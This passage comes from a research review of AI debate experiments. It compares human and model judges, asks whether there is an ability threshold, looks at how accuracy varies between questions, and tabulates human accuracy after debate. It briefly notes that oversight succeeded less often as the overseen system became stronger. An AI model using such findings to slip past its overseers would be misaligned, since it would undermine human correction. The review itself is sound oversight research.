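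People did not show this pattern. In the technology debates, those who started with the false view gained the most, although they also had the most room to improve. In the COVID-19 debates, both groups gained equally. This is evidence against the idea that a mistaken belief alone puts a person below the threshold. It is weaker evidence against an ability threshold, because someone can be wrong about supersonic aircraft and still be good at evaluating arguments, and none of these experiments measured that skill separately.

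The effect of debate might instead change gradually with ability. Elasky and colleagues point out that in Engels and colleagues' four oversight games, success rates fell as the overseen system became stronger. But those rates were estimated from Elo ratings, using a formula that always produces a smooth curve, so they would be unlikely to reveal a sharp threshold. In the technology debates, the gains did not increase steadily with the judge's ability. The smallest model lost the most, and people gained the most, although they knew less about the questions than any of the models. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help models most when the gap between judge and debater is neither very small nor very large. They call this interpretation tentative, and the human results don't fit it neatly.

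Judges' accuracy differs most clearly between questions. In Liu and colleagues' study, it was 43 points higher on the easiest story than on the hardest, a gap five times the effect of rhetoric. By Irving and Askell's reasoning, adding independent judges and taking a majority vote would raise accuracy on the easiest story and lower it on the hardest.

Human accuracy also varies widely between experiments:

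| Experiment | What judges had to go on | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations from a hidden story | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments that cited sources | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Short arguments, with no outside research allowed | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Each side's choice of facts from a hidden story | about 52% |

People did best when they could see verified evidence, much as earlier experiments found that quotations helped more than arguments. But the judges also differed between experiments, and better or more practised judges could also explain the ranking. Khan and colleagues selected theirs from a larger group, and judges in the COVID-19 experiment averaged about nine debates each. Judges in the last two experiments read only one, apart from a practice round in the detective study. To separate the two explanations, researchers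 would have to measure how well people evaluate arguments and then have the same people judge several kinds of question.
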